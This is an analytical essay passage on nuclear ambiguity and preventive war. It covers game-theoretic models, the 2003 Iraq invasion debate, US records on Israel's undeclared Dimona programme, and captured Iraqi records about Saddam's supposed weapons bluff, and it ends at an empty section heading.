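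Suppose a programme must overcome two technical hurdles, with a 30% chance of clearing the next one each year, and that a finished bomb would be obvious. After one year without news, the chance that only one hurdle remains is 30%. If no bomb has appeared, that chance rises to 46% after two years and 56% after three. A government that attacks once it passes 50% would therefore attack after three years, even if it had learned nothing new. Such an attack would have a 44% chance of hitting a programme that had not cleared its first hurdle. The bomb would also have a 22% chance of appearing before the government acted. If a spy reported in the second year that the programme was still stuck at the first hurdle, the estimate would fall to zero and the crisis would pass, but the estimate would then start rising again.

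In Bas and Coe's model, this kind of chance produces surprise bombs, recurring crises and mistaken wars even when the two governments' aims stay the same. They report that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain how most real confrontations of this type developed and ended. They also find that delaying a programme or monitoring it better can encourage proliferation. One possible reason is that a government confident that it will detect the last stage waits longer to act, which gives the programme more time to finish unnoticed.

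Uncertainty about timing also affects negotiations. In a later article on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that agreements are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, whereas an early one might rely on sanctions. A late deal also has to be more generous, because the state has more to give up, so a state that expects one may reject an early offer and continue its programme.

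### The dispute over Iraq

Debs and Monteiro argue that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a rational preventive attack that turned out to be mistaken. In their account, Washington feared that nuclear weapons would make Saddam immune to outside attempts to remove him, and after the 1991 Gulf War it expected to win another war easily. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American officials more worried about what Iraqi weapons could do and less confident that intelligence would give them enough warning. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, but their findings were ambiguous.

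The United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. Debs and Monteiro point out that North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses with conventional weapons. They also argue that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because the United States already had few options against the country.

Their explanation holds whether or not Saddam created the doubt on purpose. They mention that he may have wanted to keep Iran, Israel and audiences at home unsure. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded after the invasion that he did, but historians who have read the Iraqi records dispute this. The model works equally well if Iraq simply could not prove that it had no programme.

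Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, agrees that the United States could not rely on Iraq's promises, but he denies that private information was an important obstacle to a settlement. He argues that both governments deluded themselves. The Bush administration had already decided that Saddam was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send accurate signals to several audiences at once. Lake also faults bargaining theory for ignoring domestic interest groups and the costs of governing Iraq after the war. He concludes that scholars need a new behavioural theory of war.

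In a later exchange, Lake wrote that everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing weapons, which would leave no uncertainty for a model to explain. In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro reply that officials were not certain that Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. They accept that the administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of evidence from Iraq and that both sides misperceived the situation. But they argue that war could have happened without these misperceptions.

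By the middle of February 2003, 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait, and Saddam had become far more cooperative. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, later recalled that the Iraqis had become "almost frantic" in submitting material and finding people to interview. The political scientist Spaniel argues that if uncertainty had been the problem, Washington would have negotiated at this point. Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports remained ambiguous until the war began. They add that even if Washington had known that Iraq had no programme in March 2003, its fear of missing a later one might have been enough to cause war.

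This answer makes Iraq's opacity less important, because even if inspectors had established what Iraq had in March 2003, they could not have established what it would do in 2008. Debs and Monteiro acknowledge that their theory cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. They show that a government with these fears could rationally have attacked, but Lake's criticism is largely about where the fears came from.

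Lake also objects that information and commitment problems exist everywhere, so they cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea. Gartzke made a related point in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that states face uncertainty in both peace and war, so uncertainty alone cannot explain why one occurs rather than the other. Debs and Monteiro respond that the severity of these problems varies, and their comparison with North Korea gives this some support. For a stronger test, researchers would need to measure how large a power shift governments feared in many cases, without knowing which cases ended in war.

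Besides misperception and uncertainty, the cost of peace is a possible cause of war. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that peace can be so expensive that both sides expect to be better off fighting, and attributes the Iraq War to the costs of continued arming.

### When doubt endangers the weak

In the preventive war example, a state attacks if it believes the chance that its rival is arming is above one in three. The same level of suspicion would deter an opportunist that gains 1 from attacking an unarmed neighbour and loses 2 from attacking an armed one. The effects differ because a finished weapon can hurt an attacker immediately, whereas an unfinished one gives the enemy a reason to attack before it is ready.

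The larger the power shift an enemy fears, the less suspicion it needs before it attacks. If the enemy would lose 10 units by attacking, a feared shift of 30 units justifies an attack when the chance of that shift is 33%, but a feared shift of 1,000 justifies one when the chance is only 1%. Debs and Monteiro connect American policy after 2001 with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Cheney, which called for treating unlikely but disastrous threats as certain. A weak state that encourages doubt about whether it has a very powerful weapon may therefore risk attack even if its enemies think it is probably bluffing.

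If attacking would hurt the enemy more than the largest shift in power it fears, suspicion alone will not provoke a preventive war. But then the weak state could also arm openly without provoking a war, because the damage an attacker would suffer already protects it. North Korea's conventional forces gave it this kind of protection.

The models also differ on whether an unarmed state would want to prove that it is unarmed. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, it refuses inspectors because proof of weakness would encourage opportunists. In the preventive war example, it would want to prove that it was not arming, to avoid being attacked on suspicion, but it may have no convincing proof, especially about what it will do later.

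Spaniel suggests a partial solution: even inspectors who cannot see everything can close off the cheapest places to build a weapon, which makes a secret programme more expensive. In the example with 20% detection, arming is worth 20 to the target before subtracting the cost of the programme. If inspections raised that cost from 15 to more than 20, the target would have no reason to arm, even if the chance of detection stayed the same. The stronger state would need to know that the cost had risen, but it would not need proof that the target was unarmed.

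## Documents on Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons

In models of preventive war, a secret weapons programme is most exposed before it has produced a weapon. Israel's programme was at this stage from 1958, when construction began at Dimona, until about 1967. Much of what outsiders know about those years comes from American records that the historian Avner Cohen has published with William Burr of the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets government documents declassified. In *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015), they argue that Israel hid the project mainly from the United States, not from its Arab enemies. France was supplying the reactor, and Washington might have pressed the French to cancel the project or insist on international inspections.

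### The textile plant

In September 1960 the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, toured the Negev by helicopter with Addy Cohen, an Israeli treasury official. When someone asked about a large construction site, Addy Cohen said it was a textile plant. At 87 he said he had made this up on the spot, thinking of a real textile plant near Dimona. But when the Americans challenged him in December 1960, he had told them "that was our story at the time", which sounds more like an agreed line.

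The story lasted only a few months. An American businessman had already mentioned a reactor to diplomats in July, and photographs from late 1960 showed its dome. On 8 December, American intelligence agencies estimated that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then described the reactor as a peaceful step toward nuclear power. Israel was making specific false claims and wanted the Americans to believe them, so this was not yet strategic opacity.

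Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe a report in which a committee of American experts correctly concluded, as early as December 1960, that Dimona was for weapons and would include a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Until the late 1960s, every later American intelligence report that Burr and Cohen know of treated the existence of such a plant as an open question. American scientists visited Dimona to settle the question, but their visits helped to prolong the mistaken belief that it had no such plant.

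### What visitors to Dimona did not see

President Kennedy wanted American scientists to inspect the Dimona reactor twice a year. In July 1963 he warned Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about it. Eshkol took more than six weeks to reply, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which published the letters. He accepted regular visits in principle but avoided committing to two a year. The Americans came once a year from 1964 to 1969.

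The visit of January 1964 lasted about 11 hours. The team believed it had seen every significant facility and that Dimona had no means of extracting plutonium. It concluded that Israel would need two or three years to make a bomb after deciding to do so. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) describes how this conclusion shaped the American response when Eshkol asked, late in 1964, to postpone the next visit until after an election in November 1965. American experts calculated that a two-year gap would give Israel time to build a reprocessing plant while the reactor produced 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. Washington therefore asked for a visit within weeks, and Eshkol set it for 30 January 1965.

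The calculation was careful, but the underground plant was already under construction. In September 1963 Eshkol had told senior ministers he was afraid the American visitors would find it.

The State Department asked for conditions that might have exposed what Israel was hiding: at least two days on site, full access to buildings and operating records, independent measurements, and an account of any plutonium. Eshkol refused, saying the Americans must come as guests, not inspectors. The 1965 team got ten hours, and its hosts ended the tour before it had entered every building. The team still reported "no near-term possibility of a weapons development program".

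The French journalist Pierre Péan later wrote that Israel completed the plant around 1965 and began producing plutonium late that year or in 1966. The plant went down six storeys, and none of the American teams learned of it. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026) reports, citing an Israeli documentary, that officials walled off the elevator before each visit.

Cohen and Burr think that a thorough inspection would have given the Americans a real chance of discovering the truth, but President Johnson did not force the issue. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) show that members of the 1969 team believed their own government was unwilling to back a real inspection. Unlike the infallible inspectors in Baliga and Sjöström's model, the visitors to Dimona saw only what their hosts chose to show them. A clean report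 was therefore weak evidence, yet it led Washington to accept a longer wait before the next visit. The State Department also hoped to use favourable findings to reassure President Nasser of Egypt. If it did, Israel's deception of the United States may also have reassured Egypt.

### Two meanings of "introduce"

In a 1965 memorandum of understanding with Washington, Israel pledged not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, but the two governments had not agreed on what "introduce" meant. This began to matter in November 1968, when Israel was negotiating to buy 50 F-4 Phantom jets. American officials saw the sale as their last good chance to get Israel to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, negotiated with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador.

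The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for one session records Rabin's summary of the American terms, under which Israel would not test or deploy strategic missiles or acquire nuclear weapons, and would ratify the treaty and admit inspectors. According to the record of the next session, Rabin replied that Israel had not come to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel", even for 50 Phantoms. He offered to repeat the pledge and to promise that the planes would never carry nuclear weapons. He also objected to the word "inspect", and Warnke offered to change it to "visit".

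Warnke and Rabin disagreed about what the pledge ruled out. Warnke thought a country introduced nuclear weapons by physically possessing them, while Rabin thought it did so only by testing them and declaring them publicly. Cohen and Burr (2006) report in *Israel crosses the threshold* that Warnke realised from this that Israel already had the bomb. Israel had secretly assembled two nuclear devices during the war of June 1967, so it had already broken the pledge as Warnke understood it, but not as Rabin did.

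The sale went ahead with the disagreement unresolved. In his letter of 27 November, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israelis Request Phantoms, U.S. Wants Conditions* (1968), Warnke accepted the Israeli pledge but restated the American definition, under which possessing nuclear weapons would be a breach. He also confirmed that Washington could cancel the sale if Israel acted inconsistently with its pledge, but Israel had not accepted that definition.

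Rabin's reading made the pledge much harder to disprove than the story that Dimona was a textile factory, which anyone with a photograph of the reactor dome could refute. Under his reading, a country could keep a complete arsenal in storage without "introducing" it, so even an inspector who found the bombs could not have shown that the pledge was false. The formula suits *amimut* because it sounds like a denial but is compatible with any number of undeclared weapons.

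### The understanding between Nixon and Meir

Soon after Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, his officials concluded that Israel had a bomb or was close to one. They agreed that this was bad for the United States but disagreed about what to do. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to stop the programme. Joseph Sisco, who handled the Middle East at the State Department, doubted that anything short of an open confrontation would work and expected one to cause a political uproar at home. David Packard, Laird's deputy, wrote in July that failing to apply pressure would amount to "a conspiracy with Israel". *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) shows that Packard and others were prepared to threaten future arms deliveries if Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, stonewalled.

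Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was more willing to settle for secrecy. In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, Kissinger (1969) reasoned that the United States could not control the programme and might not want to try. The one aim it might achieve was to persuade the Israelis "to keep what they have secret". He thought this would be enough because the international consequences would begin only when the programme became public knowledge.

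Kissinger also gave two arguments against telling the Israelis that this was the aim. Telling them would make the United States complicit while it professed to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and it would allow Israel to let the world know "indirectly but unmistakably" what it had, without breaking any promise. In the second argument, Kissinger anticipated how the policy came to work. Hints could frighten Israel's enemies, while the lack of any announcement spared Washington from having to respond. Burr and Cohen caution that nobody knows whether Nixon ever received this version of the memo.

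Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage, so Packard and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, had nothing to threaten Rabin with when they met him on 29 July. They asked whether Israel would sign the treaty, whether non-introduction meant non-possession, and whether Israel would hold off producing or deploying its Jericho missiles for three years. Rabin gave no answers, and the matter was put off until Prime Minister Golda Meir's visit to Washington.

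Nixon and Meir met alone on 26 September 1969. No record of the conversation has come to light in either country, and Cohen and Burr call their reconstruction informed speculation. They think Meir probably acknowledged that Israel could build nuclear weapons and may have called them a last resort. The best evidence is a later memo in which Kissinger noted that Nixon's "primary concern" was that Israel should not visibly introduce nuclear weapons or start a test programme.

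In October Rabin answered the three questions, saying that Israel would not become a nuclear power, that it would not deploy strategic missiles before 1972, and that its next government would consider the treaty. Kissinger asked him how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons. Rabin replied only that the Israelis preferred their own formulation. Kissinger advised Nixon to accept that formulation anyway, because it would give the administration "a rationale for standing down". In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. The White House also ended the visits to Dimona.

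Both governments gained from this arrangement. Israel kept its weapons, its American aircraft and a degree of diplomatic protection. The United States avoided a dispute with a friendly country and could go on urging others to join the treaty. But the documents do not prove that Meir's restraint led to Nixon's tolerance. In February 1969, seven months before they met, the White House had already told officials not to press other countries to sign the treaty, and by mid-July Nixon had decided against using the Phantoms as leverage. He might have tolerated an Israeli bomb whatever Meir promised, but her offer to keep it invisible made his tolerance much easier to defend.

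Formal models in which silence works by keeping a rival unsure do not fit this episode well. By September 1969 the State Department was advising Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", and Nixon later said that he had known for certain. The US government only needed to be able to act as though it was unsure.

### Keeping a known secret

Some of the people expected to maintain the policy did not know it existed. State Department officials were still trying to arrange another visit to Dimona in June 1970. Nixon had promised the American ambassador to Israel a record of his meeting with Meir, but when the ambassador asked for it, Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen one. In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew. The CIA was willing to say it believed Israel had produced nuclear weapons, but State Department officials wanted a vaguer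 answer because they feared that a plain statement would leak and "would have the effect of fact". Newspapers had been reporting the same belief for years, so the officials evidently thought that government confirmation would do damage that press reports had not.

Israel's military censor reviews publications on security matters. Israeli journalists can discuss the arsenal if they attribute their claims to foreign reports, but they cannot confirm it on their own authority. Officials either repeat the pledge not to introduce nuclear weapons or make jokes. The textile plant has become a euphemism, and CNN reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu used it in a July 2026 speech when he mentioned meeting the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission.

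The government has punished unauthorised disclosure severely. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the Sunday Times photographs and technical details of the weapons programme, including the underground plant. Before the paper published them, an Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome, where the Mossad seized him and took him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage after a closed trial. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the authorities barred him from leaving the country or speaking freely to foreigners.

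Israel kidnapped Vanunu, and trying him for revealing secrets suggested that they were real. Francis Perrin, who had run France's atomic energy commission, also confirmed to the Sunday Times that Dimona had been a weapons project from the start. Israel's official position did not change. Foreign governments already knew what Vanunu had revealed, so punishing him probably did more to deter other insiders, who might have disclosed more sensitive matters such as the number of weapons and war plans.

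The policy also depends on Israel staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so Israel could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. It would then have to disarm, or violate the treaty and hide its arsenal from inspectors. Outside the treaty, Israel does not have to disarm or open Dimona to inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects a small American-supplied reactor at Soreq but has never inspected Dimona.

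For a similar reason, Israel has resisted a fissile material cutoff treaty, which would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In 1998 Israel reluctantly allowed the Conference on Disarmament to open negotiations, but Netanyahu told President Clinton that Israel would not sign. The treaty would let Israel keep any weapons it already had, but verifying it would probably bring inspectors to Dimona, and their measurements could help outsiders work out how much plutonium Israel had made.

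### Whether, how many and when

In the mid-1960s American officials were unsure whether Israel had decided to build nuclear weapons. By 1974 the American intelligence agencies had jointly concluded that Israel had produced some, and Vanunu's photographs persuaded much of the public in 1986. Officials have also let the truth slip, and a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio from Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, and 29 House colleagues, published in May 2026, lists several examples (Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro, 2026). In December 2006 Robert Gates, at his confirmation hearing as defence secretary, included Israel among the nuclear powers surrounding Iran. Six days later Ehud Olmert, then Israel's prime minister, named Israel alongside America, France and Russia while discussing Iran's wish for nuclear weapons. In 2023 an Israeli minister, Amichai Eliyahu, called dropping a nuclear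 bomb on Gaza "one of the possibilities".

The number of weapons is less certain. In 1986 the Sunday Times concluded from Vanunu's evidence that Israel had between 100 and 200. In November 2026 Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists put the total at about 90 warheads, the same as the federation's 2021 estimate. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* also reports that they found signs of continued investment at Dimona, but that commercial satellite images did not show what the new buildings are for.

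Outsiders can estimate an arsenal from how much plutonium a reactor has produced and how many missiles and aircraft could carry warheads. If the government publishes nothing, they have to rely on assumptions, and small differences in these can change the estimate considerably. A reactor that made 20 kilograms of plutonium a year for 40 years would have produced 800 kilograms, enough for 200 warheads at 4 kilograms each or 160 at 5 kilograms each. An estimate of 90 warheads would mean that the state had left about half of its plutonium out of warheads, perhaps because it had few missiles to put them on.

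Outsiders are least certain about when Israel would use the weapons. The 30 Democrats asked Rubio whether Israel had told American officials of any red lines in the war with Iran, and whether further strikes on Dimona could lead Israel to consider nuclear use. This is largely ambiguity of intent, which openly nuclear states also maintain. If Israel declared that it had exactly 90 warheads, its enemies would still have to guess what would lead it to use one.

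### Attacks, arms races and sanctions

Supporters claim that the policy deters Israel's enemies while avoiding an open arms race and sanctions. But suspicion of nuclear weapons did not prevent a major conventional war in 1973. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in Sinai and on the Golan Heights on 6 October, three years after the New York Times had reported that Washington assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. The suspicion may have limited the attackers' aims, since neither army tried to conquer Israel itself. But Egypt's army also had good reason not to advance beyond the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles, and both countries mainly wanted to recover land they had lost in 1967.

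Cohen and Burr find that Israel avoided any public display of its nuclear capability, in word or deed, even in the worst days of the 1973 war. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of Meir's ministers, later told Cohen that Defence Minister Moshe Dayan had suggested preparing for a nuclear demonstration and that Meir had refused. If his account is right, Meir kept her promise to Nixon during a crisis in which breaking it was a real option.

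In 1991 Iraq fired about 40 Scud missiles at Israel. Iraq had chemical weapons but armed the missiles with conventional explosives. Fear of Israeli nuclear retaliation could explain this, but so could American threats or doubts about whether the chemical warheads would work.

Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024 and about 180 ballistic missiles that October. It fired hundreds more in June 2025, after Israel attacked it, and again after the United States and Israel went to war against it on 28 February 2026. In the 2026 war, Iran targeted the nuclear facilities at Dimona. Its leaders evidently did not expect conventional strikes, even on the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, to bring nuclear retaliation, though they may have avoided larger attacks for fear of it.

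None of these cases isolates the effect of opacity. The attackers believed or strongly suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons, so they would have learned little from an announcement. Open possession doesn't always stop limited attacks either. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain openly had nuclear weapons. Any attacks that opacity prevented can't be observed, and Israel's enemies had other reasons for restraint, including its conventional strength, its American support and, in Egypt's case, the 1979 peace treaty.

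The argument about arms races depends more directly on Israel's silence. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that if Israel announced it had nuclear weapons, other countries in the region could face more pressure to acquire them too. No Arab state has acquired a nuclear weapon, and Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981. But Iraq, Libya and Syria all had secret nuclear programmes, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Military force may have done more than Israel's silence to keep other states in the region from getting the bomb.

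The letter from Castro and his colleagues contains evidence for both sides. It quotes 2015 testimony by Anthony Cordesman, a Washington defence analyst, that Iran was motivated partly by seeing Israel's well-developed nuclear missile force. If so, Israel's silence did not stop Iran from reacting to the weapons. But the letter also quotes Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who said in 2023 that Saudi Arabia would have to get a nuclear weapon if Iran did. He had made no such public commitment in response to Israel, although it had been a suspected nuclear power for half a century. This fits the argument for opacity, but the prince may simply fear Iran more than Israel.

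American laws from the 1970s restrict aid to countries that trade in certain nuclear technology or test nuclear devices, and CNN notes that openness could lead to sanctions or arms embargoes. Openness would also revive awkward questions about how Israel got its materials, including hundreds of pounds of enriched uranium that went missing from a plant in Pennsylvania. But any sanctions might not last. The United States imposed sanctions on India after its 1998 tests but lifted most of them within a few years, and Congress later passed a special exemption for nuclear trade with India. The 30 Democrats offered to work on legislation if disclosure caused similar legal problems for Israel. Israel may also have less aid to lose, since President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States might end nearly $4 billion in military aid to the country.

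### Disclosure and the challenge in Congress

Cohen thinks the policy has outlived its usefulness. In 2006 he and Burr called for a new understanding in which Israel would tell the truth about its weapons. They argued that official taboo and total secrecy conflict with liberal democracy, because citizens cannot hold a government to account for weapons it will not discuss. The silence also exposes the United States to charges of a double standard and makes it hard even to discuss a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. They preferred the openness of the American nuclear deal with India, though they thought that deal was flawed.

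The American records support the point about accountability, since secrecy kept the terms of Nixon's understanding from the diplomats who had to carry it out, and later from Congress. Evidence that the policy has become less useful abroad is weaker. *The Worst-Kept Secret*, the Cairo Review's review of Cohen's 2010 book, accepts that real accountability needs considerable transparency but warns of a "dangerous downside". If Kissinger and the State Department were right that an official statement has effects that rumours do not, neighbouring governments that have tolerated the rumours might find an announcement harder to tolerate, because their own citizens could then demand a response.

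As a compromise, Israel could disclose selectively, confirming that it has nuclear weapons and explaining who controls them while keeping their number, design and location secret. This would allow an open debate in Israel without helping an enemy plan an attack. But the confirmation is the part most likely to provoke neighbours or trigger sanctions, so Israel would lose much of the protection that silence is supposed to provide. The numbers and locations it would still keep secret matter mainly for fighting a war.

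The pressure for disclosure now comes partly from Congress. *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (Rostampour, 2026) describes the May letter as a rare challenge to American policy. At a hearing in March, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, had told Castro that he could not answer a question about Israel's nuclear capabilities. The lawmakers asked what rule had prevented him from answering and who had issued it. They also asked about Israel's warheads, launchers and plutonium, and about American plans in case Israel considered using nuclear weapons. They argued that the United States was fighting alongside a country whose possible nuclear weapons it refused to discuss.

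The State Department told them to ask the Israeli government. When Castro questioned Rubio at a hearing in June, Rubio said that "most of the world assesses that they do" have nuclear weapons. He also stressed that Israel had never acknowledged a programme, according to Jewish Insider's *Rubio defends Israeli operations in Lebanon, despite Trump-Netanyahu spat* (2026). CNN called this perhaps the frankest public assessment by any American diplomat, but Rubio stayed within the policy by attributing the belief to the world and not to his own government.

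In *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*, Castro said he looked forward to a briefing and that Rubio had committed to providing more information. He later told CNN that the American position was "reckless and dangerous", because the United States was fighting beside Israel without knowing its red line for nuclear use. Officials could tell Congress about red lines and contingency plans in a closed briefing, without the public confirmation that both governments have avoided since 1969. That would not address Cohen's complaint about democracy, because voters in both countries would still have to rely on foreign reports and slips of the tongue.

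## Captured records on Iraq's missing weapons

Unlike Israel, which has nuclear weapons but refuses to confirm it, Iraq said it had no banned weapons. This was essentially true by the mid-1990s, but few foreign governments believed it. When Saddam fell in 2003, American forces and Iraqi dissidents seized millions of pages of official files and the tapes he routinely made of his meetings. Historians have used this material to test the popular theory that he wanted foreigners to keep suspecting he had banned weapons.

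### From the ceasefire to the invasion

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq could not freely export oil until it had done so. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body called UNSCOM took on the rest. Iraq declared parts of its chemical and missile programmes but hid its work on nuclear and biological weapons. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to include only activities the inspectors already knew about. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of political scientist Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), shows that Iraq largely kept to this rule until 1995.

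The inspectors were more thorough than Saddam had expected. In July 1991 he ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret, and Iraq failed to document what it had destroyed. A later CIA review found that Iraq had also got rid of most of the records that could have confirmed the destruction. If inspectors know that a state made 100 bombs but can find the remains of only 80, they cannot tell whether the other 20 were destroyed or hidden. Charles Duelfer led the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. His *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) reports that Amir al-Sa'adi, one of Saddam's advisers, thought the secret destruction had hurt Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait.

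At Rashdiya, where Iraq had developed centrifuges for enriching uranium, engineers tried to hide this work by stripping the laboratory, removing the topsoil and building an exact replica without detectable traces of uranium. When inspectors at Al-Atheer asked for a better explanation of what eight buildings had been for, Saddam let them demolish the buildings rather than admit that scientists had worked on nuclear weapons there.

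In July 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological agents but denied putting them in weapons. The next month Kamel fled to Jordan, where he told inspectors about biological warheads and a 1990 crash programme to build a nuclear bomb. Officials in Baghdad were unsure how much he would reveal, so they moved boxes of hidden documents to his chicken farm and steered the inspectors there so that he would take the blame. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look long forgotten.

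The CIA later judged that this handover was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that Iraq's major concealment operations ended in 1995. At the time, Western governments took the handover as proof of how well Iraq could deceive them. UNSCOM began investigating the concealment itself, which led it to Saddam's palaces and security services.

Iraq's relations with the inspectors collapsed in the summer of 1998. Laboratories had found traces on Iraqi warhead fragments that suggested the nerve agent VX, though later French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. In July an inspector found an Iraqi Air Force document about chemical munitions used in the war with Iran, and Iraqi officials seized it. Iraq suspended cooperation in August, and the inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

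Inspectors returned in November 2002, when the United States was threatening war. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres, but no stockpiles of banned weapons. The invasion began in March 2003, and in 2004 Duelfer concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its illicit weapons capability in 1991. American troops recovered thousands of chemical munitions over the following years, but these dated from before the Gulf War.

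### The case for deliberate doubt

Former officials told Duelfer's group that Saddam believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the 1980s, that missile attacks on Tehran had helped end the war with Iran, and that fear of his arsenal had kept the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. Duelfer concluded that Saddam therefore publicly acted as if he still had these weapons, mainly to deter Iran. On this view, he was trying to disarm enough to end sanctions while leaving enough doubt to protect himself, and he never reconciled the two aims.

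This conclusion is stronger than the testimony behind it supports. Ali Hasan al-Majid, a cousin of Saddam known as Chemical Ali, told interrogators that Saddam liked to say the "better part of war was deceiving" and wanted to avoid looking weak. But he also said that Saddam had never discussed deception as a policy. Al-Majid was facing prosecution over gas attacks on the Kurds, and Duelfer cites him as an example of an uncooperative witness. Humam Abd al-Khaliq, a former minister, said that pride had kept Saddam from admitting that Iraq had no real weapons programme, but he too had never heard Saddam talk openly about bluffing.

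The best-known evidence comes from the FBI's interviews with Saddam Hussein. After American troops captured him in December 2003, agents held 20 formal interviews and at least five "casual conversations" with him between February and June 2004. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) published the records. The lead interrogator, George Piro, was one of the bureau's few Arabic speakers, and his superiors hoped Saddam would feel a rapport with him and come to depend on him.

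In a conversation on 11 June 2004, Saddam said that Iran was the main reason he had kept inspectors out. The Mail & Guardian's 2009 headline said that his "weapons bluff was aimed at Iran". UPI's *Saddam says Iran threat to Iraq, docs say* (2009) reports that he believed the inspectors would have identified where Iran could do Iraq the most damage. He also said that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike, which he saw "as less of a threat than exposing themselves to Iran", according to Piro's record, quoted in HeraldNet's *FBI notes*.

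Saddam's remark about inspectors does not describe a bluff, since even a ruler with a weak army and no secret weapons would not want foreigners touring his bases and reporting where he was vulnerable. This is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring that could prove compliance might also reveal what an enemy needs in order to attack. Piro's note that Iraq "could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran" comes closer to describing a bluff, but the words are Piro's summary, not a transcript.

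Piro also sometimes suggested answers to Saddam. emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness, Saddam Hussein* (2009), a post on a blog hostile to the Bush administration, reproduces a long extract from the same FBI record. Piro asked how Iraq would have dealt with Iran once sanctions ended. Saddam replied that he would have sought a security agreement with the United States. Piro said that this would have taken time and Iraq would apparently have had to rebuild its weapons. Saddam answered that Iraq would have done what was necessary. In his memoir, Duelfer called this the clearest statement of Saddam's intentions he could have asked for. The exchange concerns future weapons, not a bluff about existing ones, but it is a reason to read Piro's summaries with care. Duelfer was also drawing on Piro's work, so their accounts are not independent.

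Saddam had his own reasons to talk about Iran. He was awaiting trial, cared intensely about his place in history, and was speaking to an American whose government also distrusted Iran. It was more flattering to explain the disaster by saying he had been protecting Iraq from Iran than by saying nobody had believed him.

A second set of interviews came from the Iraqi Perspectives Project, an American military study led by Kevin Woods, a retired army officer. Several senior Iraqis told its researchers that for months after the invasion they had thought hidden weapons might still exist, although they insisted they had no direct knowledge of any. *Even as U.S. Invaded, Hussein Saw Iraqi Unrest as Top Threat* (2006), an article by the journalists Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, reports that Saddam stunned his top commanders three months before the war by telling them Iraq had no such weapons.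 One general, Raad al-Hamdani of the Republican Guard, gave Saddam's approach its lasting name, "deterrence by doubt".

Even if Saddam's own generals were unsure about the weapons, this would not show that he wanted foreigners to be unsure too, because he kept his generals ignorant of many things. During the war with Iran, he had separated control of chemical weapons from the military leadership. In the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), Woods describes how Saddam discouraged senior officers from even communicating with one another, to stop them from plotting. They would probably have been unsure about the weapons whether or not he was bluffing. They also had an interest in telling their captors that they knew nothing.

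### What Saddam told his own officials

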